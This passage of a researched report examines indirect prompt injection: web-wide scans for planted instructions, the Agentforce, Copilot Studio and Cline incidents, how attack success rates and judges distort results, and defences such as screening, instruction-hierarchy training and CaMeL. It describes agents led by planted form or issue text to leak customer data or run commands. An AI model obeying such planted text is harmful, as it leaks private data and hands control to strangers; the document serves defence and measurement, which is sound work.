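The search method also limits what the study can conclude about the style of planted instructions. Many of the search phrases were commands to replace the model's task outright, so the sample was bound to contain many instructions of this kind. The researchers report that 99% of the instructions fit this pattern, and they recommend that defences look for it first. A keyword search would miss a review written in the style of the politer emails from the LLMail-Inject contest.

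Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used the company's Gemini model to classify the purpose of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A smaller number were meant to steal data or delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. Most seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025.

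Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several hundred. Only one page in 124,000 contained planted instructions in October 2025, but *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a Help Net Security article on Google's study and another by the security company Forcepoint, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

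### Web forms that reached business assistants

Web-wide counts give little idea of the risk to one company whose assistant reads text from strangers. In three cases from 2026, such text reached, or could have reached, an assistant with access to something valuable.

Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two flaws. Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build AI agents that work with their customer records. Researchers entered instructions in a sales enquiry form that anyone could fill in without an account. The agent treated the text as trusted and could email out details of other potential customers. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a similar product, text in a SharePoint form could make an agent send customer data to an outsider's email address. Both companies have patched the flaws.

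Both forms are examples of stored injection in an ordinary setting. A company invites enquiries from strangers, saves them, and later has an agent read them. The agent needs access to customer records to be useful, so the stranger's text and the private data enter the same context.

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, credits Capsule Security with discovering both flaws. The leaks were researchers' demonstrations, although the title suggests that attackers stole data. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists the Microsoft flaw as "Not Exploited", with an official fix, and rates its severity at 7.5 out of 10, partly because an attacker would have needed no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's description, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection,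 an older category of software fault in which a program runs an outsider's text as a command.

### The Cline attack

The third case led to a real compromise. Cline is an open-source programming assistant whose developers use GitHub, where people report problems by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025 they added a bot, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and sort new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the bot could run commands on its host computer, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. An attacker could therefore put an instruction in an issue's title, have the bot carry it out, and use that access to reach the keys that Cline used to publish its software.

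Adnan Khan, the security researcher who wrote *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026 and got no useful answer to that report or several later messages. He made it public on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. But when Cline's staff replaced the publishing keys, they deleted the wrong one for npm, where developers download software packages. On 17 February somebody used the key that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant from the memory experiment. Cline withdrew that version about eight hours later.

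*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads and treats the issue title as the established cause. Khan calls the bot only the most obvious path. Cline's records showed signs of tampering from 31 January, before the weakness was public, but Khan could not tell whether the intruder had come in through the bot. The post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the bot but does not identify an issue that was used in the attack. The key was certainly stolen, probably through prompt injection, but that cause is inferred.

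Cline describes the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the intruder changed nothing else. The same weakness had exposed the keys for Cline's editor extension, which is far more popular than the command-line tool. Cline had announced five million installations, and many copies update automatically. Cline replaced those keys correctly on 9 February and found no unauthorised versions of the extension.

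The bot ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Dziemian's contest, but it carried out the planted instruction in every attempt in Khan's private copy of the project. The contest's attack success rate included failed drafts of attacks, while Khan was repeating wording that worked. Cline's software also inserted the title directly into the bot's instructions, as some chatbot plugins do when they insert reviews into the system prompt.

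| | Salesforce Agentforce | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text was stored | Public form for sales enquiries | SharePoint form | Title of a public GitHub issue |
| Effect | Agent could email out customer records | Agent could send customer data to an outsider | Altered software, downloaded about 4,000 times |
| Demonstration or attack | Demonstration | Demonstration | Attack, with a presumed first step |
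| Fix | Patch by Salesforce | Patch by Microsoft | Bot removed, publishing keys replaced |

Cline removed its bot rather than trying to make it better at ignoring instructions in titles. It also decided that any future automation would not be able to run commands.

### Evidence of intent

Reports from the summer of 2026 suggest that more people are planting instructions for gain. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for planting such instructions. A week later, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reported that white text on a white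 background, an old trick for influencing search engines, had turned up in a US court filing.

White text on a white background is unlikely to be accidental, so these finds are good evidence of intent. They are much weaker evidence of harm, because a payment request on a page does not show that any agent has made a payment. They add to the findings from October 2025, when the largest group of planted instructions consisted of requests for little more than nonsense.

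### Rare instructions and costly successes

At the measured rates, an assistant that reads pages at random faces little danger. If it read a million pages a day as plain text, about eight would contain a planted instruction. It would obey 3.9% of these, or roughly one every three days, most often by producing random numbers. This estimate is probably too high, because many of the instructions are in headers that plain text leaves out.

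However, attackers choose their targets deliberately. Cline's bot read every new issue, so a planted title would certainly reach it, and an attacker could have prepared the wording on a private copy first, as Khan did. One success was enough to expose the publishing keys. Multiplying the web-wide frequency of planted instructions by the average compliance rate would therefore have made Cline's risk look misleadingly small.

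An assistant's abilities therefore matter more to its owner than the number of planted instructions on the web. If the outdoor shop's chatbot only answers questions, a planted review can mislead customers or send some of them to a rival, and the owner can reasonably take comfort in how rare such reviews are. If the chatbot can also look up orders and send emails, the shop is in much the same position as a company using the Salesforce agent, which one entry in a public form could have caused to release other people's details.

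## What does an attack success rate measure?

In Khan's private copy of the Cline project, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the planted instruction in every attempt. In Dziemian's contest, 0.5% of attempts against the same model succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a late 2025 benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against the model was 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred.

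All five figures can be correct. An attack success rate is a fraction, and testers differ in what they count as a success, what they divide by, how often they try, whether they adapt their attacks and how they judge the replies.

### What counts as success

When Maple's team tried to reproduce published jailbreaks for the MLCommons benchmark, some worked less often than the original papers reported. The team says this is partly because researchers have no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some researchers count any reply that doesn't explicitly refuse, some require a real attempt at the task, and others require a reply that achieves the harmful purpose.

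If a chatbot answers a request for a phishing email with vague remarks about persuasive writing, it has not refused, but its reply would be no use to a criminal. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, was designed for this problem. Like the McGill audit, it uses a language model to grade whether a reply refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The gap between definitions of success can be wider still when a model can use tools. In WASP, OpenAI's o1 started 85.7% of the attacker's tasks and finished 16.7%.

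The requests also have to be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. If a chatbot gives those tips, its measured attack success rate rises even though the answer is harmless. Of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

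### Attempts, prompts or goals

Many testers calculate the attack success rate by dividing by the number of goals, not by the number of attacks as the name suggests. For example, *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the rate as the share of forbidden questions for which the attack worked.

Suppose a tester has ten goals, writes five prompts for each and sends every prompt four times. Of the 200 attempts, 12 succeed, and these successes come from seven prompts that cover four goals.

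| Denominator | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12 / 200 | 6% |
| Prompts that worked at least once | 7 / 50 | 14% |
| Goals reached at least once | 4 / 10 | 40% |

The 6% figure better indicates how often a casual attempt works, while the 40% figure is more useful for judging how much a persistent attacker could eventually obtain.

### One try or a hundred

Any rate that counts a goal as reached after one success rises with the number of tries. If each try had a 2% chance and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

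1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one jailbreak method far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one, both on Llama 2 13B. They generated 392 replies to each request with their own method and judged the one that looked most harmful, but generated and judged only one reply with the established method. Chouldechova's team likens this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

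Repeating a request many times can produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova's team sent each of the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, without a jailbreak and with a high randomness setting. The model gave at least one successful reply to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

Real tries are not independent, however. Some goals are much harder than others, and a model that has resisted one wording 50 times will probably resist it again. Suppose that half of all goals have a 4% chance per try and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 2%, but the chance of success within 100 tries, averaged over all the goals, is now:

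0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.49, or about 49%.

In the Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% on one try to 33.6% over ten tries and 63% over a hundred. If the tries were independent, it would have risen to 38% and 99%. Dependence between tries can also help the attacker, because a person who learns from each failure may be more likely to succeed on later tries.

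More attempts do not always reveal a weakness. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A result such as "0% over 200 attempts" should therefore be reported with the environment in which it was measured.

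### How much a small test can show

If a tester runs an attack ten times and it never works, the true rate could still be substantial. A 95% exact interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The two-sided version allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the upper limit is the rate p at which ten failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31.

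No successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, and this applies to every 0% based on ten runs in the bottle-shop experiment. Chatbots at 13 of 100 shops repeated details from reviews, which gives an interval of roughly 7% to 21%. A tester would need about 370 runs without a success to bring the upper limit below 1%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a more impressive zero success rate from 2026. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which puts an upper limit of about 2.8% on the success rate. This limit assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the model will face, but testers choose scenarios deliberately. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate against the same model was 2.0% after 15 attempts.

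A confidence interval for an attack success rate accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for poorly chosen attacks or errors in judging whether an attack succeeded, and running one wording a thousand times doesn't show how often a different wording would succeed.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attacks in response to the defence. Fixed tests take little effort to run and repeat, but a developer can block the known wordings without blocking others.

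In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so faulty scoring is unlikely to explain the high rates.

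That test assumed an attacker with ample computing power and full knowledge of the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumed a weaker attacker who learns only whether each attempt worked. PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injections, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

The weaker attacker is realistic for the outdoor shop, because somebody who posts a review can ask the chatbot about the bottle, see whether the reply mentions the rival, and edit the review.

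A published gap between fixed and adaptive attack success rates can come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports low fixed rates for several defences and adaptive rates of up to 50%. But the fixed rates cover 420 cases, while the adaptive rates cover only 40 of them, which the researchers chose because they were vulnerable. A 50% rate on those 40 means 20 successful attacks, or 4.8% of the full set if adaptive attacks had failed on the other 380. The real figure is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published results.

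The success rate of a fixed set of attacks also depends on which models the attacks originally worked on. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their contest on other models. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models succeeded on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on weak models rarely succeeded on stronger ones. A test built from attacks on an old or weak model will therefore make a newer one look safer than it is.

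An adaptive rate depends on the attacker's skill and budget, so it is not the true rate either. Two adaptive results are comparable only if the testers put in similar effort.

### The full path of a stored injection

The chance that a stored injection does harm when a visitor asks a question is the product of four chances:

P(harm) = P(collected) × P(retrieved | collected) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(effective | obeyed)

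The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose two shops have chatbots that can send emails, and harm means that a planted review makes a shop's chatbot email a customer's details to a stranger. The numbers below are invented.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Site's software collects the review | 90% | 90% |
| Search retrieves it for the question | 50% | 2% |
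| Model obeys it | 10% | 40% |
| Email system allows the message | 80% | 80% |
| **Result of a test that puts the review straight into the context** | **8%** | **32%** |
| **Chance of harm over the full path** | **3.6%** | **0.58%** |

If a test inserts the review directly, it measures only the last two factors. It makes Shop B look four times as vulnerable as Shop A, although Shop A's customers face about six times the risk. The direct test is still useful because Shop B's low risk depends on its search rarely finding the review, and a change to the search software could remove that protection.

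Testers can't safely multiply factors from different experiments. A review worded to match many questions may be easy to retrieve, but the model may be less likely to obey it, so testers have to measure all four factors on the same texts and questions. The visitors' risks are also linked, because the software collects the review once for everybody. The risk at Shop A is 4% for each question if the software collects the review and zero if it doesn't.

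### Who decides whether an attack worked

Ran's team reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found four ways of judging whether an attack succeeded. Some researchers read the replies themselves. Others counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase from a list of familiar ones, or used a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. The rest instructed a general chat model to grade the replies.

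Researchers check an automatic judge against human labels with two measures. Recall is the share of successful attacks that the judge detected, and precision is the share of its reported successes that people confirmed. The table includes results from *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (Gao, 2026), which used 596 labelled replies, and from the INFUSE benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, where the judges evaluated records of whole agent runs.

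| Judge | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One widely used keyword list, two datasets | 94–99% | 53–58% | Ran and colleagues, 2024 |
| Trained classifier | 97% | 84% | Gao, June 2026 |
| Three general chat models | 6–65% | 81–94% | Gao, June 2026 |
| GPT-4o mini alone, on agent runs | 60% | 71% | Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Majority vote of three models, on agent runs | 95% | 93% | Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026 |

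The keyword list found nearly all the successes but also counted many harmless replies, because a useless reply often contains no apology. In Gao's data, the classifier would count about 117 successes for every 100 real ones, while the chat model with the lowest recall would count six or seven. The choice of judge could therefore make a vulnerable chatbot appear safe.

Human raters also disagree with each other. Nguyen's team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.85 between human annotators, 0.92 between the three-model vote and the human consensus, and only 0.53 for GPT-4o mini alone. In the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers rated 40 replies. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component ratings.

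Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate r is:

r = h × a + f × (1 − a), so a = (r − f) / (h − f).

If a judge has h = 90% and f = 5%, a reported rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 5.9%. But h and f can differ between chatbots. In one of the team's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on each system's replies, the reported rates are 46% and 60%, which makes the first system look safer than the second.

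Repeated tries make a judge's false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a chatbot that never complies still has a 63% chance of at least one reported failure in 100 independent tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found real cases of this. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and agreed on only 1,437 (22%). The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts are clear. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

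Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of those replies. The title somewhat overstates this result, because one judge had already flagged every reply in the study, so the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, were missing.

When an attack tries to trigger an action, a tester can avoid most of this by checking the log. A program can check whether the chatbot called the email tool with the attacker's address, and it will give the same answer every time. Such checks also make mistakes. Nguyen's team compared a log-and-file check with its model judge on about 40,600 runs, and the two disagreed on 10.8%. The judge alone reported a compromise in 3,367 runs, and the check alone in 1,022. In a sample of 50 disagreements, the judge had mostly flagged agents that began the attacker's task without finishing it, while the check had mostly flagged commands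 the agent would have run anyway.

For the outdoor shop, a program can search each reply for the rival's name. This works well because the attacker's goal is to get a specific word into the reply. The search would still count a reply that names the rival only to say that the shop doesn't stock it, so the tester should read the matches and ask the same questions with the instruction removed from the review.

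### What a report should include

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring and publish the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. Nguyen and colleagues add that testers should report the task, the software around the model and the limits on its resources along with the model's name. The table applies this advice to the shop's test, with invented details and results.

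| Minimum information | Example for the outdoor shop |
|---|---|
| System and date | Model version, system prompt, chatbot software and role given to reviews; 1 December 2026 |
| Route | Web interface of the shop's own site |
| Attacker's goal | Reply recommends the rival brand |
| Attacker's means | One review of up to 100 words; attacker does not know the visitor's question |
| Stages covered | Review placed straight into the context; collection and retrieval not tested |
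| Fixed or adaptive | Fixed; one wording |
| Counts | 14 successes in 200 attempts, each in a new conversation |
| Rate and interval | 7%; roughly 4% to 11%, for this wording only |
| Judge | Search for the rival's name, then one person read every match; a second person checked 50 other replies and found no missed successes |
| Comparison without the instruction | 0 recommendations in 200 attempts |
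| Usefulness | 194 of the 200 replies under attack gave the correct washing advice |

Publishing the result of every attempt is even better, because other researchers can then calculate the rate per prompt or per goal. Without these results, they can't correct the comparison afterwards. Chouldechova's team found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

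## Which protections have been shown to work, and against which route?

Suppose the outdoor shop finds that a planted review makes its chatbot recommend a rival brand in 7% of replies. The shop can add protections at several points between the review form and the customer's screen, but a protection at one point often has no effect on text that enters at another. The table lists the main protections in the order text reaches them.

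| Protection | Visitor's own messages | Stored text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening visitors' messages | Covered | Not covered | Blocks some harmless questions |
| Screening stored text | Not covered | Covered | Loses some genuine reviews |
| Marking untrusted passages | Little effect | Depends on the model | Almost none |
| Training models to rank instructions | Covered | Covered, often less well | Some refusals, some loss of ability |
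| Limiting tools | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Fewer features |
| Planning before reading (CaMeL) | Not covered | Covered for actions, not for wording | Some tasks fail |
| Human confirmation | Little effect | Covered if the user notices | Interruptions |
| Safe display of replies | Covered for code | Covered for code | Some formatting |

### Screening and marking text

A screen is software that checks text for signs of an attack before the model receives it, using a list of suspicious phrases, a trained classifier or both. A screen on the chat box can catch direct injections and jailbreaks, but the reviews don't pass through it, so the shop needs a second screen either where reviews enter the knowledge base or where retrieval adds them to the context.

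A filter built to screen chat messages may be poor at catching instructions planted in the content a chatbot reads. The two chat classifiers in the INFUSE tests cut the success of planted instructions by only about a quarter. UGCBuster, from the plugin study, flags customers' text regardless of its wording, but if that text is withheld, the chatbot can no longer pass on useful details from it, such as a complaint that a lid leaks.

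The software can keep a review but enclose it in markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as information. Shbita and colleagues give the example of spotlighting, which marks untrusted passages with ordinary text. Any developer who uses a model through an API can add such markers. The protection depends on the model following that instruction, however. In the simulated bottle shop, the markers roughly halved the attack success rate on OpenAI's models but did not lower it on Google's.

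### A layered defence for a support chatbot

Ahmed and colleagues built a customer-support chatbot with a knowledge base of 500 product documents and protected it with three layers. The first screened visitors' messages. The second labelled each part of the context by its source and scanned retrieved passages for explicit commands. The third checked the finished reply for leaks, by comparing it with the system prompt, and for harmful content or a change of persona. They ran the chatbot on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the table gives averages over the three models.

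| Layers switched on | Attack success rate | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Screen on messages | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels and scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Check on replies | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Source labels, scan and check on replies | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

NeMo Guardrails, an existing open-source system, let 35.1% of the attacks through and blocked or altered 8.4% of the harmless questions. The three layers together added about 61 milliseconds to each reply, a delay a visitor would not notice.

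The researchers tested the screen on 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. The 5,080 samples cited in the abstract are the whole dataset, of which 80% was used for training and 10% for tuning. Many of the attacks were GPT-4o paraphrases of others in the set, so the training data probably included close variants of the test items. That would make the screen appear more effective than it would be against unfamiliar wording. The sources described in the paper also add up to 2,240 attacks, not the published total of 2,840.

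A more serious problem is that the reported false alarm rate falls when layers are added. The first layer, which screens messages, blocked or altered 5.1% of harmless questions by itself. Later layers cannot undo those errors, yet the rate for all three together is 4.8%. Ahmed and colleagues explain the drop by saying that the second layer removes injections before the third checks the reply, but harmless questions contain no injections to remove.

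The paper also says that the layers achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. Separately they lowered the attack success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which adds up to 79.6, whereas together they lowered it by 60.1. It is fairer to assume that each layer stops the same share of whatever reaches it:

71.4% × (44.2 / 71.4) × (51.8 / 71.4) × (38.6 / 71.4) ≈ 17%.

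The measured 11.3% is better than that, so the layers do seem to catch different attacks.

Ahmed's framework ranks retrieved passages above the visitor's messages, whereas OpenAI's scheme gives tool output the least authority. Ahmed's order suits a knowledge base that only staff can write to. It would be a mistake for the outdoor shop, because it would rank a stranger's review in the knowledge base above the customer's question.

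Of the 32 attacks that got past all three layers, eight were hints in retrieved documents, such as an FAQ entry ending with a bracketed remark that suggested a different style of answer. The scan missed them because it looked for commands. A planted review could easily take the same form, and an attacker who knew about the scan would have good reason to write one that way. The researchers used a fixed set of attacks, so the 11.3% figure does not show how well the framework would work against an attacker with that knowledge.

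### Training models to rank or separate text

Instruction hierarchy training covers both routes because it teaches the model how much authority to give each source of instructions. In the original experiment by Wallace and colleagues, it improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against system prompt extraction by 63%. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Current models resist injection much better than earlier ones, but they still handle direct injection better than indirect. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on 7 October 2026. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which is about one failure in 10,000 compared with one in 35. Differences between the attacks used may explain part of the gap, but a high score against direct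 injection does not show that a model resists indirect injection equally well.

StruQ and SecAlign, two methods by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, train the model to separate instructions from data. StruQ puts the developer's instruction and the outside text in separate fields, divided by special symbols that the software strips out of any incoming text. It then trains the model on examples where the data field contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. This is close to the parameterised prompt that Willison hoped for in 2022, but the model learns the separation and can still make mistakes. SecAlign adds pairs of replies to the same poisoned prompt, one that follows the user's instruction and one that follows the planted text, and trains the model to prefer the first. Meta's version of SecAlign did far worse against emails replayed from the LLMail-Inject contest than in earlier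 benchmarks.

In October 2026, Shbita and colleagues at IBM extended the idea with LLMON, a notation that gives every instruction and every piece of data its own identifier. A separate block specifies the one instruction to carry out and the data to use. The symbols marking these blocks are reserved, so nobody can produce them by typing ordinary text. During training, the researchers added competing instructions that the block did not specify, without changing the correct answer.

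| Model | Planted text in language tasks | Planted text in tool results | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, conventional training | 100.0% | 99.2% | 66.7 |
| Granite 4.1 3B, LLMON | 0.1% | 5.6% | 66.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, conventional training | 96.3% | 52.8% | 74.2 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, LLMON | 0.02% | 3.1% | 72.8 |

The middle columns are attack success rates. The training reduced the models' general performance only slightly, although the larger model's mathematics score fell from 84.1 to 79.6. The tests used published attacks of known types, and the training data included 130,000 examples of planted instructions. Because the contest emails got past SecAlign, the near-zero rates need to be confirmed against attackers who adapt. Such methods also require control of the model's training, so a company that uses a provider's API can only choose a model whose provider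 has done something similar.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic exposes Claude to prompt injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. The company also uses classifiers to scan untrusted content entering Claude's context.

### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a provider's published report of its tests on a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports prompt injection results separately for each surface, the kind of environment the model works in. The safeguards in the last column inspect tool results for planted instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

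| Surface | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and computer screens | Fixed set of 1,804 from public contests | 1 to 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not tested |
| Coding | Automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
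| Computer screen | Automated attacker | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Written against Claude Opus 4.7, then reused | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The coding tests were only partly adaptive, although Anthropic describes the automated attackers as adaptive. The security firm Gray Swan trained the first coding attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so it never adjusted to Fable 5.1. However, it had practised on the test scenarios themselves, which a real attacker could not do. Anthropic rightly calls the stronger attacker a stress test rather than a forecast.

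Even so, the two coding rows show how much the attack success rate depends on the attacker. Replacing one attacker with a better-trained one raised the rate from 9% to 57% against Fable 5.1 and from under 3% to 91% against Claude Opus 5. The safeguards helped in both cases, cutting Fable 5.1's rate by more than three-quarters, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

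Changes to a benchmark also affect the results. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's contest attacks. After Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the Fable 5.1 card reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. On this later version, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

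The computer-screen result suggests progress. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. The later test, in which Fable 5.1 failed in two scenarios, also had 14, so it probably used the same ones. The browser result of zero failures in 110 scenarios is also good, but the true failure rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3.3%.

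None of these surfaces is a shop chatbot that reads reviews. The closest is ordinary tool use in the contest benchmark, where no attack on Fable 5.1 worked in 15 attempts. That benchmark covers severe harms such as stealing data or moving money, and a model that refuses to move money might still pass on an injected recommendation for a water bottle. Fable 5.1 is also no longer the newest model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

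A newer model can resist prompt injection better overall but become more vulnerable to one route. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became less resistant to instructions in text that users paste into the chat, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the behaviours developers should plan for. Three of the 15 plugins that collected reviews put retrieved text in a user message, where a review could look much like something the customer had pasted.

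### Limiting what the chatbot can do

The protections described so far are meant to stop the model from obeying the wrong text. Others limit the damage when it does. If the shop's chatbot has no email tool, no visitor or review can make it send an email. If it has one, the shop's software can restrict the tool to the address on the customer's account. Such limits work against both routes, and testing them doesn't require measuring an attack success rate, because they don't depend on the model. Rewriting a tool's instructions, as Kaya's team did, only makes a successful attack less likely.

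This protection limits what the shop's chatbot can do. A chatbot that can look up an order only for a logged-in customer cannot help somebody who has lost their password.

CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), allows more tools by controlling how untrusted text can affect them. It works in four steps:

1. A first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the tool calls needed.
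2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those origins against rules that the developer has written, for example that an address found in a review may never receive customer data.

CaMeL completes its program before any model reads the review, so an instruction planted there cannot add a step. With this guarantee, CaMeL completed 77% of the user tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The design is poorly suited to tasks that depend on instructions found along the way, such as "do whatever the email asks".

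CaMeL's guarantee covers actions and the movement of data. If the customer asks which bottle to buy, the second model still has to read the reviews to answer, and a planted review can make it recommend a rival brand. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a visitor who is the attacker.

### Confirmation and display

Some applications ask the user for confirmation before sending a message or spending money. This can stop a stored injection, because the customer never wanted the action and can refuse it. It does little against direct injection, because the attacker is the user and will approve the action. It also fails if the action doesn't trigger a confirmation request. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use planted text to extract data without any action by the user.

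People can also approve the wrong action. In Dziemian's contest, participants produced thousands of attacks that harmed the user while the assistant's reply looked normal. Users also stop reading approval requests when an agent sends one every minute. None of the benchmarks for planted instructions described here included a person who approved or rejected each action, so they don't measure how often confirmation works.

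The last protection, removing code from the reply before the page displays it, works whichever route the text took, but it doesn't change what the reply says about the bottle.

### Protections that help on only one route

Providers' safeguards against jailbreaks mostly look for dangerous subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when classifiers detect certain topics, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5. The classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher claimed to have bypassed them, Anthropic reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. Even a perfect filter of this kind would pass a water bottle review ending in "[instruction to mention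 a rival brand]", because the subject is not dangerous.

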